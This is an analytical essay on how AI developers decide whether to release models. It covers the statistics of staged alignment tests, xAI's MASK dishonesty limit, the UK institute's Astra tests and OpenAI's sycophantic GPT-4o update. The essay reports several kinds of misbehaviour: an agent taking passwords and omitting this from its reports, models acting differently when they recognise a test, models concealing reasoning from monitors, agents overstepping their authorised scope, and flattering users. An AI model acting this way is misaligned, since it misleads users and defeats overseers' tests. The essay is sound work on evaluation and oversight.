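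Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It wanted the extra weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

That makes it different from Anthropic's earlier pauses. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company stopped some training in the summer after Claude took unauthorised actions. Anthropic used that time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed environments in which its models work. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and each reassigned team had to meet "exit criteria". Anthropic distrusts fixed gates for alignment, but it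 evidently finds them useful when it knows what it has to repair.

Nothing so obvious forced Anthropic to wait in November, and waiting put it at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic's decision to delay its start anyway shows that competition does not always defeat good intentions.

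The delay is also awkward for Anthropic's own argument, since the company slowed down alone and seems to have survived. Its shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, closed 15.9 per cent higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading proves very little, and six weeks is far shorter than the open-ended pause Anthropic feared. But the episode suggests that a developer could promise a short delay in advance without ruining itself.

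Nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell how much the company gave up. It disclosed the delay after the delay had begun, and it had published no earlier schedule for comparison. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle on such a public deception. METR's staff at Anthropic may be able to settle the question if they can see the original plan. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reported that the company has continued its smaller-scale research, so the delay sets it back less than a complete stop would.

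The condition for resuming is loose. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, so the same people will set the standard, measure the progress and decide whether it is enough. They may do this conscientiously, but if pretraining begins in January, outsiders won't be able to tell whether Anthropic met a demanding standard or was just unwilling to wait longer, unless it publishes what changed.

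Amodei considers a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This larger promise has the same weakness. According to thezvi, Amodei does not explain how he would discover that Anthropic could not build AI safely. Anthropic could answer this criticism without adopting a pass mark. It could list the findings that would change its mind, such as evidence that a model had deliberately hidden its abilities from testers, and explain itself publicly if it carried on after one of them occurred.

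Amodei has also announced a rule that almost entirely avoids the problem of measurement, because it can be applied without defining an aligned model. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research into making its successors more capable. Amodei suggests that a law might begin with 60 to 90 days. With a similar wait between Heron's test results and its launch, the developer would still have to decide whether to release the agent, but the Thursday release could not go ahead before anyone had read the results.

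Amodei proposes legislation that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is consistent with Anthropic's reason for dropping its own pledge, because a law that bound every American developer would remove much of the disadvantage of stopping alone. Legislators would still have to decide what counts as a matching improvement in alignment, using the same immature science that made Anthropic reluctant to fix its own thresholds.

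## Can alignment be measured well enough to decide a release?

Whoever decides on Heron's release has the same evidence, which is six violations in 500 staged tasks. That rate measures how often Heron misbehaves in situations the testers chose, but its clients care about how often it will misbehave in their own offices next year. Whether the first rate is a good guide to the second depends partly on arithmetic and partly on whether Heron behaves the same way when it can tell a test from real work.

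Statistically, it is easier to justify refusing a release than approving one. A few violations can be enough to show that an agent is unfit, but finding none in the same number of tasks shows much less than most readers of a system card would guess.

### What 500 tasks can show

If Heron's true rate were one violation in 500 tasks, the most its developer allows, a 500-task test would find six or more violations less than 0.1% of the time. The product team can still argue that the tasks were unfair, but it can't blame the result on bad luck.

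A pass is much weaker evidence. An agent that breaks the rule once in 250 tasks, twice as often as the developer wants, has about a 41 per cent chance of passing, because it will often break the rule at most once in 500 tasks. If the team makes a trivial change and tests again after each failure, the chance of passing within three attempts is about 79 per cent. The developer should therefore decide beforehand how many attempts it will allow.

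A stricter developer might want to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true violation rate is below 1 in 1,000. An agent at or above that rate should pass the test no more than one time in 20. If an agent's rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, its chance of completing *n* tasks without a violation is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent at about 3,000 tasks. The same claim requires about 4,750 tasks if the testers see one violation, and about 7,750 if they see three. With no violations in 500 tasks, Heron's developer could claim only that the rate is below about 1 in 170.

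These figures hold only if the tasks are independent of one another and typical of the work Heron will do. Testers rarely have such tasks. If they write 30 scenarios and run each a hundred times, they have 3,000 results but may have learned about only 30 situations. The figures also depend on somebody noticing every violation, which is harder when the agent leaves violations out of its reports, as Heron did in four of six cases.

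Even a proven violation rate of 1 in 1,000 might not be good enough. If Heron's clients give it 200,000 tasks a day, they will get about 200 violations a day. For the worst outcomes, such as an agent sabotaging the company that built it, a developer might want a rate below one in a million, which would take about three million clean tasks to prove. Nobody can run that many by staging tasks one at a time, so the case for release has to rest partly on measures such as limits on what the agent can access.

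The choice of test scenarios can matter more than their number. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model worked against its user in 14 per cent of the scenarios in a sabotage test. The testers gave it wide powers and showed it evidence of extreme wrongdoing, such as somebody intentionally flooding a village. Some people would think the model did the right thing. The figure is useful for studying how Grok behaves under extreme pressure, but nobody could convert it into a rate for ordinary office work.

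### When the model recognises the test

Suppose Heron recognises 80 per cent of its staged tasks as tests and commits no violations in those. The testers measure a violation rate of 0.1 per cent across all the tasks. All of the violations came from the 20 per cent that Heron mistook for real work, so its rate in those tasks was 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 0.5 per cent. If Heron also recognises its clients' work as real, the clients will get five times as many violations as they would expect from the system card.

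This assumes that Heron never mistakes a client's job for a test, and that the tasks it failed to recognise as tests are otherwise typical of clients' work. If it sometimes mistakes a real job for a test, the true rate is lower than 0.5 per cent. If the most tempting tasks were also the easiest to recognise, the true rate could be higher, because the testers would not have seen how Heron behaves on such tasks when it takes them for real work.

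Recognition also reduces the number of informative trials. If Heron completes 3,000 tasks without a violation but recognises 80 per cent of them as tests, only 600 are informative, which support only a claim that the violation rate is below 0.5 per cent. The testers would need 15,000 tasks to support the original claim.

Developers can check what a model writes while it works for signs that it recognises a test. xAI ran an automated audit of Grok 4.20, in which an AI system built detailed scenarios to push the model towards particular kinds of misbehaviour. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for Grok 4 and 8 per cent for Grok 4.1. xAI called this rate low but not negligible, and warned that the model could also recognise a test without saying so.

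The published figure of 9 per cent doesn't show how many more tests the model recognised silently, and this could greatly change the estimated violation rate in use. If the model commits no violations in tests it recognises, and it recognised only 9 per cent of them, a measured rate of 0.1 per cent would rise to just 0.11 per cent in use. If it silently recognised another 71 per cent, the rate in use would be 0.5 per cent.

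Written reasoning may also be getting less reliable as evidence. OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. In late November 2026, Business Standard relayed an Axios report that some advanced internal models had shown signs of concealing their reasoning or producing misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. The sources were anonymous and the models are unreleased, so outsiders can't check this. If the report is even partly true, a model that mentions tests less often could be recognising fewer of them, or it could have stopped mentioning the ones it recognises.

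### xAI's limit on lying

Very few developers have published a number that a model's behaviour had to meet. The clearest case is the limit of one in two on the MASK benchmark, which xAI (2025) introduced in its *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August. The company changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

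In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to measure whether a model says what it believes, separately from whether its beliefs are correct. They wrote 1,500 examples, published 1,000 and held back 500 to check whether developers were training models on the published ones. Each example puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. They then ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms to find out what it believes. If the model has a consistent belief but contradicts it under pressure, they count that as a lie.

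In one example, quoted in the AI Lab Watch post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure used across the examples, including asking the model to invent statistics, continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, or stand by something false it said earlier.

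Ren and colleagues avoided made-up company names and other details that would reveal that it was a test, and they left out matters of opinion. They used another language model to sort the answers and checked it against 150 examples they labelled by hand. The two sets of labels agreed 86.4 per cent of the time, which is respectable, but errors in sorting could still change the result for a model near a pass mark.

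MASK would do little to catch Heron. It counts only false statements as lies, so it would not have counted the four reports that left out a password. It doesn't count evasive answers either, so a model can score well without being very honest. In the AI Lab Watch post's example, Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of cases and was honest in only 14 per cent. In the rest, it mostly dodged the question or had no settled belief.

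#### Where did one in two come from?

In the later version of its framework, from December, xAI (2025) states the limit in a single sentence and does not explain why it chose 50 per cent rather than 10 per cent. The limit was not ambitious, since eight of the ten models whose scores Ren and colleagues listed in March 2025 were already below it. The exceptions were DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok 2. When xAI published the limit, it was already selling Grok 4, which scored 43 per cent.

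That doesn't prove that xAI picked the number because its current model could meet it. It might have wanted to rule out the worst behaviour while it worked on something better, and it said it planned to add other thresholds. But a developer that chooses a limit after seeing its own results should explain why the limit is right, because outsiders will otherwise assume it chose the limit so that its model would pass.

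The results for later models come from xAI's own model cards, Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, and The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*.

| Model | Dishonesty rate | Test | xAI's limit at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | MASK | None yet |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | MASK | Under 50% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 47% | MASK | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.1 | 49% in its thinking mode, 46% otherwise | MASK | Under 50% |
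| Grok 4.20 | 27% | Modified MASK | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified | None |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified | None |

Grok 4.1's thinking mode scored 49 per cent on MASK, one point below xAI's limit. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes MASK as a set of 1,000 questions. If those questions represent a larger range of similar situations, the score has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the true rate could easily have been above the limit. The model would have needed a score of about 47 per cent to show with 95 per cent confidence that its true rate was below the limit. xAI had set the limit on the score itself and had not said how it would treat a result this close, so the model passed.

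#### A model that missed the limit

Six days after the framework set this limit, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI released the model even though the rate was too far above the limit to be explained by chance or a few grading errors.

xAI gave two reasons. The model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4, and xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant because it was meant for programming. The first reason is fair for catastrophic risk. The second is weaker, since xAI acknowledges in the same card that customers could use the model for general chat through its API. Lying under pressure also matters in a programming agent, because programmers rely on its reports about whether its code works.

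The AI Lab Watch post correctly objects that xAI never acknowledged breaking the limit, but it slightly overstates the case in calling the limit unconditional. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison of the companies' frameworks quotes a clause from the August document under which the benefits of a release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". xAI didn't invoke this exception in the model card. It argued that the score was not a serious concern, rather than that the benefits justified it, and named no one who had approved an exception.

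xAI might reasonably have decided that a limit designed for chatbots was wrong for a programming model. It could then have said so before the test, or recorded an exception afterwards with a name on it. What it published instead was a failing score and an explanation of why the score didn't matter, which is very hard to tell apart from having no limit.

#### Did the test measure the right thing?

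The post's deeper criticism is that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The model in the zoo example lies because its instructions push it to promote the zoo. A more frightening model would have aims of its own and behave well until people trusted it, and it could get a perfect score. xAI itself warned in the framework that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises a test. The post adds that the score would become less meaningful if xAI trained its models to improve it.

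These are good reasons not to treat a low score as proof that a model is safe, but weaker reasons to ignore a high one. If a client asks Heron whether last night's backup worked, a lie can harm the client even if Heron has no secret aims. Honesty under pressure is worth requiring for its own sake, as long as nobody presents the result as evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

#### The current version

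The xAI framework that took effect on 30 June dropped the MASK limit without replacing it with another number (xAI, 2026). xAI still requires evaluations before it releases a model to the public, but the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were. This makes it easier for xAI to discount unfavorable results as well as flawed tests.

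xAI then changed the grading as well. In xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from August 2026, it uses what it calls MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. That is a sensible correction for the zoo example. But the new scores, 0.67 per cent for Grok 4.5 and 1.90 per cent for Grok 4.6, can't be compared with the old ones, and nobody outside xAI can tell how much of the improvement comes from the models. If xAI had kept its limit of 50 per cent and changed only the grading, the limit would have become almost impossible to fail. A developer that wants a lasting pass mark has to fix the grading along with the number, or run both versions on the same model when it changes.

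### "Very low" and "low"

Anthropic weighs the evidence on a model's alignment and states a judgement in words, without using a pass mark. It rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and as "low", which is worse, for Claude Opus 5.5. It released both models.

In a rating like this, Anthropic's staff can consider things that a MASK score leaves out, such as what access a model will have, whether monitoring would catch it misbehaving, and how far to trust a test that the model might have recognised. Because the rating is about risk rather than behaviour, it can get worse even when the model's habits haven't changed. A more capable model with the same habits could do more damage, or the staff might have become less sure of their tests. These call for different responses, but a reader can't tell from the two-word rating alone which of them happened.

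The words also lack a numerical scale. If "very low" means about a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm in a year and "low" means about 1 in 1,000, the risk rose about tenfold between the two models. If the two ratings stand for much closer odds, the change might be trivial. Anthropic could give rough odds, as weather forecasters do, which would at least let readers see whether two assessments disagreed.

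None of Anthropic's own commitments on alignment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to refuse release at a particular rating, so "low" was not really a pass. Somebody at the company would probably still have stopped Opus 5.5 if the rating had been "high", but that would have been a new decision.

xAI released a model that missed its numerical target, while Anthropic published a rating that made its newer model look worse, so having a number doesn't show that xAI's approach was stricter. Anthropic could keep its graded judgement and use it to decide releases by stating, before the next assessment, which rating would stop a release and who could make an exception. The staff who choose the rating would then feel some pressure to pick one that allows the release, so they should be in a separate group from those who want to launch the model.

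### The UK institute's test of Astra

The UK AI Security Institute got a much more worrying result when it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests switched off. Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack involves tampering with software or a service that the real target relies on. The Next Web reported the figures in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

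The runs were simulated, so no real company was harmed, and Astra may have treated some of them as an exercise. They also lacked the filters that ordinary customers would have had. So 29.2 per cent is not an estimate of what Astra does for its users. But staying inside an authorised task is one of the clearest alignment requirements, and a developer shouldn't have to depend on a filter to enforce it.

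The comparison with Sol needs care because the institute's figures cover only completed attacks, which require both willingness and skill. If Sol attempted the attack just as often but usually failed, the two models could be equally willing and differ only in skill. Counting attempts as well as successes would distinguish willingness from skill. But a difference only in skill would give limited comfort to somebody deciding on a release, because a model that oversteps and succeeds is more dangerous than one that oversteps and fails.

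OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, and the public learned of the institute's results on 28 September. Outside customers who signed up in the first three weeks could not have taken them into account. If a release decision is to depend on a test like this, the people making it need the result before launch, and the developer should publish the date they received it. OpenAI later shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed internal tests of whether it stayed within its authorised scope, so results of this kind can evidently influence release decisions.

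### Is it enough to do no worse than the last model?

People who want a gate have a good reply to many of these difficulties. Even if nobody can show that Heron is safe, the developer can run the same tests on the new version and the old one, and refuse to release the new one if it does worse. Faults in the tests will affect both versions, and the old version has a record with real clients. xAI made a similar argument when it released Grok 4.20, saying that with safeguards the model did not pose "significantly more risk than prior generations of models".

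Comparing two models works well when the behaviour is common in the test. If the models really differ as much as Astra and Sol did, testers need only about 30 runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. For rare behaviour, a comparison takes more work than an absolute test. To detect a rise from 1 violation in 1,000 tasks to 2 in 1,000 with the same reliability, testers would need about 18,500 tasks for each model. A developer that wants to compare models should therefore use hard, provocative tests in which even a fairly good model sometimes misbehaves.

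Faults in the tests may not cancel out when we compare two versions of a model. Suppose the old Heron recognised 40 per cent of its tests and obeyed the rule in all of those, but broke it in 0.5 per cent of the others. Its measured rate of rule-breaking would be 0.3 per cent. If the new Heron recognises 80 per cent and breaks the rule in 1 per cent of the others, its measured rate would be 0.2 per cent. The new version would look a third better, although it breaks the rule twice as often when it thinks the work is real. More capable models may well be better at spotting tests, so this error would tend to favour the new model.

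The developer also has to choose which older model to compare the new one with. In xAI's audit, Grok 4.20 went along with misuse in 18 per cent of the scenarios in which it worked as an agent, which was better than Grok 4.1 (24 per cent) but slightly worse than Grok 4 (16 per cent). On honesty, xAI compared Grok 4.20's 27 per cent on its modified version of MASK with 43 per cent for Grok 4, the same figure it had reported for Grok 4 on the original test. Unless the modification left Grok 4's score unchanged, xAI was comparing results from two different tests.

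A new model is usually better than its predecessor in some ways and worse in others. Standard jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its refusals, worked on Grok 4.6 in 0.04 per cent of cases, down from 0.73 per cent for Grok 4.5. On another set of jailbreaks the success rate rose from 1.5 to 3.9 per cent, and the model's dishonesty rate nearly tripled, though from a very low level. If nobody has said in advance which of these results would stop the release, the people who want to launch will emphasise the improvement on standard jailbreaks.

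Small declines can also add up. If a developer accepts any new model that is no more than 10 per cent worse than the last, its eighth new model could be more than twice as bad as the one it started with. The developer can avoid this by comparing every new model with the same early model as well as with the previous one.

Despite these problems, a clear decline from its predecessor on a test the developer chose beforehand is a good reason to hold a model back until somebody can explain it. On the institute's test, this rule would have held up Astra. OpenAI might then have shown that only the model's skill had changed, or that the filters reliably prevented the attacks, but it would have had to do so before the release. A comparison still can't show that a model is safe, and an agent that does no worse than its predecessor may do more harm if clients give it longer jobs and more passwords.

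### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a record of predictions checked against real use. Before letting its staff use Heron, the developer could write down the violation rate it expects from the agent, based on the staged tasks. Reviewers who don't know the prediction would then count violations over, say, 50,000 real jobs. They should work from the password system's logs, since Heron's reports are in doubt. If the predictions were within a factor of two for five or six models in a row, the developer would have a good argument for setting a pass mark on its tests. If the tests kept ranking the models in the wrong order, it should stop using them to approve releases.

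Developers could also estimate how often their models recognise tests. They could mix staged tasks with records of real work, as OpenAI already does when it replays past programming jobs, and see whether the model treats the two differently. If it behaved the same way in both, the correction for recognised tests would probably be small. A model that had learned to hide its awareness could still fool them, so they would want to look for signs of recognition in its inner workings as well as its answers.

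The hardest trial would use a deliberately planted fault. One team would train several copies of Heron, including one that takes passwords only when there is no sign that anyone is watching, and a second team would try to find that copy using the normal release tests. If the second team could do this repeatedly, with different faults and increasingly capable models, a clean result for the real Heron would be good evidence that it has no such fault. Otherwise, the developer would have to base its approval on what Heron can access and how quickly somebody could stop it.

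## Does a safety objection stop a release?

Even if everyone at Heron's developer accepts that the agent took passwords six times, the safety team still has to get the launch stopped, because no test can stop a launch by itself.

Most of what outsiders know about such disputes concerns OpenAI. Former directors and employees have described its decisions, some of them under oath, and the company published a frank account of one bad release. Much less has come out about disputes at Google DeepMind and xAI, so OpenAI may look worse than it should by comparison. Its cases are still worth comparing because the people who raised doubts had very different powers and results.

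### Going around the safety board

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. That year Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its search engine, Bing, in India, without telling them. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance, according to a New Yorker investigation relayed in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

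Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that some of those users complained during the November test about problems similar to those that embarrassed Microsoft after the public launch in February 2023, when the company limited conversations to five turns.

On paper, the safety board could have kept Heron off the market by withholding its approval. But Microsoft evidently had everything it needed to run the test without that approval. An approval requirement is binding only if something practical, such as access to the model, depends on it.

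OpenAI's directors might have complained to Microsoft about the test, but Altman did not tell them about it. In winter 2022, he also told them that the safety board had cleared three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had cleared only one. Both accounts come from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

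Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Sam Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Her testimony concerns what Altman told her, so it doesn't establish that the model skipped the review.

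These witnesses aren't neutral. Toner helped to dismiss Altman, and Murati has since founded another AI company. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI argued Musk's suit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor. Still, in each account, a person who could have objected had wrong or missing information about whether the review had taken place. None of the accounts describes a safety board that examined a model, opposed its release and was overruled.

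Toner said that Altman always had an innocuous explanation for the directors' concerns, and that after years of this the four who dismissed him could no longer believe him. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the India test was one of the red flags that led to the dismissal in 2023. But executives and staff wanted Altman back, and he soon returned.

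Dismissing a chief executive is a drastic response to a missed review. If the safety board had reported its decisions directly to the board of directors, the directors could have asked about the other two enhancements the same week.

### When the testers run out of time

A company can also avoid an objection by giving its testers too little time to find grounds for one. In April 2025, when OpenAI was about to release o3, the Financial Times cited eight people in reporting that the company had recently given its testing teams only a few days to check new models, according to the Indian news site Storyboard18. The Washington Post had already reported in July 2024 that OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a single week to meet a launch date that May, although OpenAI denied cutting corners.

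When Obsolete asked about the 2025 report for *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a spokesperson said the company's safety practices were still "really rigorous" and suggested it was unfair to say OpenAI had reduced its testing. Quick tests aren't necessarily poor, since software can now do overnight what once took people weeks. But a test with fewer tasks is more likely to miss an agent's bad behaviour. Heron broke its rule in 1.2 per cent of tasks. An agent with that true rate would have about a 30 per cent chance of a clean record in 100 tasks, compared with about 0.2 per cent in 500. With a fifth of the tasks, Heron's safety team could easily have seen no violations to object to.

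Someone also has to decide which models need a full review. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. It had earlier released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web, weeks before publishing a safety report that called it a frontier model. OpenAI may have been right about GPT-4.1, but whoever classifies a model can spare it much of the scrutiny without overruling the safety team, so the safety team should have a say in the classification.

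### The update that flattered its users

Testers had doubts about OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before the company released it. The update made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained its mistakes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

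OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for the kind of answers that users gave a thumbs-up. People often prefer to hear that they are right, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's staff offered other explanations. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, said that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. A system message is the set of standing instructions a model receives. Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, said that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback. These explanations could all be true. If the system message was partly to blame, reviewers needed to test the model with the exact system message it would have at launch.

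Before the launch, OpenAI had four main kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it covered | What it suggested about the update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model seemed helpful, respectful and true to OpenAI's published principles | Slightly off, according to some testers |
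| Safety evaluations that could block a launch | Mostly harm that a malicious user might do | Nothing specific about sycophancy |
| A trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users liked it |

Some of the experts worried about changes in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests. OpenAI had to choose between a vague warning from people who knew the model well and encouraging numbers from people who had just started using it. It relied on the numbers and later called that decision "the wrong call".

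OpenAI gave the user trial too much weight when it decided to release the update. The trial's measures included thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn, so the result was likely to be good even if the model's advice was not. The decision was harder at the time than it looks now, because a company that stopped every update that felt odd to somebody would release very little. OpenAI did not say how often its testers had had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

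An average can also hide a serious fault. If 60 in 100 people slightly prefer the new version and one acts on its bad advice, the trial will probably look like a success.

#### Why there was no test for it

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Its researchers were already studying related problems, including emotional reliance on chatbots. None of this was part of the release process. The evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with misuse by criminals and other malicious users, while sycophancy harms users who have done nothing wrong.

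A sycophancy test might not have changed the decision. OpenAI had evaluations for deception and hallucination, but it used them mostly to track progress rather than to block a launch. If it had treated a sycophancy score the same way, staff would have had a better argument against the release but still couldn't have stopped it.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April despite the testers' warning. By Sunday, after two days of real use, it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system message. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

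#### The promise to block launches

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block the launch. It would do so based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if the user trial looked good. This policy would have reversed the April decision. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

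This helped the testers, who could now point to a public promise when they objected. But OpenAI did not say who would give the new approval or how much deception would be too much. Its leadership had always been free to hold back an update that felt wrong. OpenAI had now promised that they would take the testers' warnings more seriously, which helps only if the person who decides is inclined to listen.

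### GPT-6.1 Astra

Nearly seventeen months later, OpenAI withheld a model for the kind of fault it had promised to block. On 28 September 2026 it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas. It was more deceptive, because it did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe, according to the passages thezvi quotes.

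Heron has both faults, so a developer can evidently withhold an agent for roughly what Heron did, even without a published numerical limit.

#### A threshold or a judgement?

Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users about its work, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In the reported remarks, Jain doesn't give a number or say that OpenAI had set a fixed standard before the tests. Jain also spoke of a trade-off, which suggests that somebody weighed the results.

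The difficulty, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) explains, is what people in the industry call "laziness", where an agent can take a shortcut and offer an easy answer instead of doing a thorough job. Heron may start returning half-finished work if its developer trains it to stop and ask before every doubtful step, but it may take a password without permission if it is trained to persist. A sensible limit on overstepping therefore also needs a measure of how much authorised work the agent completes, because otherwise an agent could pass by doing almost nothing.

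The most likely explanation is that OpenAI compared the new model with the old one and judged the decline too large. Unless staff had agreed beforehand how large a decline would stop the launch, the comparison was not a hard gate, and a similar result next year could lead to the opposite decision.

TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* quotes Jain mentioning an "extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment". Jain also said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well as in customers' hands. OpenAI could make that claim much easier to check by publishing the two models' scores side by side.

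#### Altman's "normal course"

thezvi reports that Altman, speaking on CNBC, treated the decision not to release the model as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. This is reassuring if it means safety staff routinely get releases stopped, but it could also mean that OpenAI abandoned an inferior product, as any software company might.

Users liked GPT-4o's flattery, so the commercial evidence favoured a release that the testers doubted. In the September decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, the commercial and safety arguments largely supported the same decision, because an agent that skips a backup and reports it as done annoys paying customers. The researchers who raised concerns about Astra may have won partly because their objection also made commercial sense.

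OpenAI gave up a model that was supposed to be a major improvement on its predecessor, especially at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. A harder case would be a model with the same strengths whose misbehaviour customers enjoyed or never noticed.

### What did it cost to refuse?

OpenAI could also keep selling other models. It had started selling GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation. Much of the work on GPT-6.1 Astra might still be useful, because OpenAI hoped to train its base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6.

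Refusing a release costs a developer much less when an earlier version is already on sale. Suppose the current version of Heron earns $10 million a month and the new one would earn $12 million. A three-month delay would cost the developer $6 million. Without a current version, the same delay would cost $36 million. With six times as much money at stake, the chief executive would have a stronger motive to doubt the same evidence from the safety team. An earlier version also makes it easier to undo a bad release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

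The refusal still came at a bad time for OpenAI, which was about to hold its annual developer conference, where it has often announced new products. thezvi thought the refusal also left Anthropic in a strong position with Claude Opus 5.5.

But OpenAI had strong reasons not to launch an agent that exceeds its authority, and doing so would have been unusually embarrassing. The company had just paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, although it said GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of those models. On the day it announced the cancellation, it apologised because its models had hacked Australian government websites in June, and it was reportedly investigating tens of thousands of other incidents. Florida's attorney general was also asking a court to stop the company from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third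 party.

The September decision is therefore good evidence that a poor alignment result can stop a release at OpenAI, but weaker evidence of what the company would do with the first model of a new generation, in a quiet month, when a competitor was ahead.

### Moving safety closer to research

By then OpenAI had changed who its safety staff report to. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, who had held senior safety roles, left the company, and Jain replaced him on an interim basis. OpenAI moved the safety department under Mia Glaese and expanded her job to vice president of research and safety. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, called the change vital, saying it would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions.

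The GPT-4o update supports Chen's point. By the time the testers felt something was off, the reward for thumbs-up ratings had already shaped the model. A safety researcher in the room when the team chose the rewards might have asked what people give a thumbs-up to besides good answers, and the team could easily have changed the training recipe. Raising the same doubt just before launch means asking for a delay, which makes the doubt far easier to ignore.

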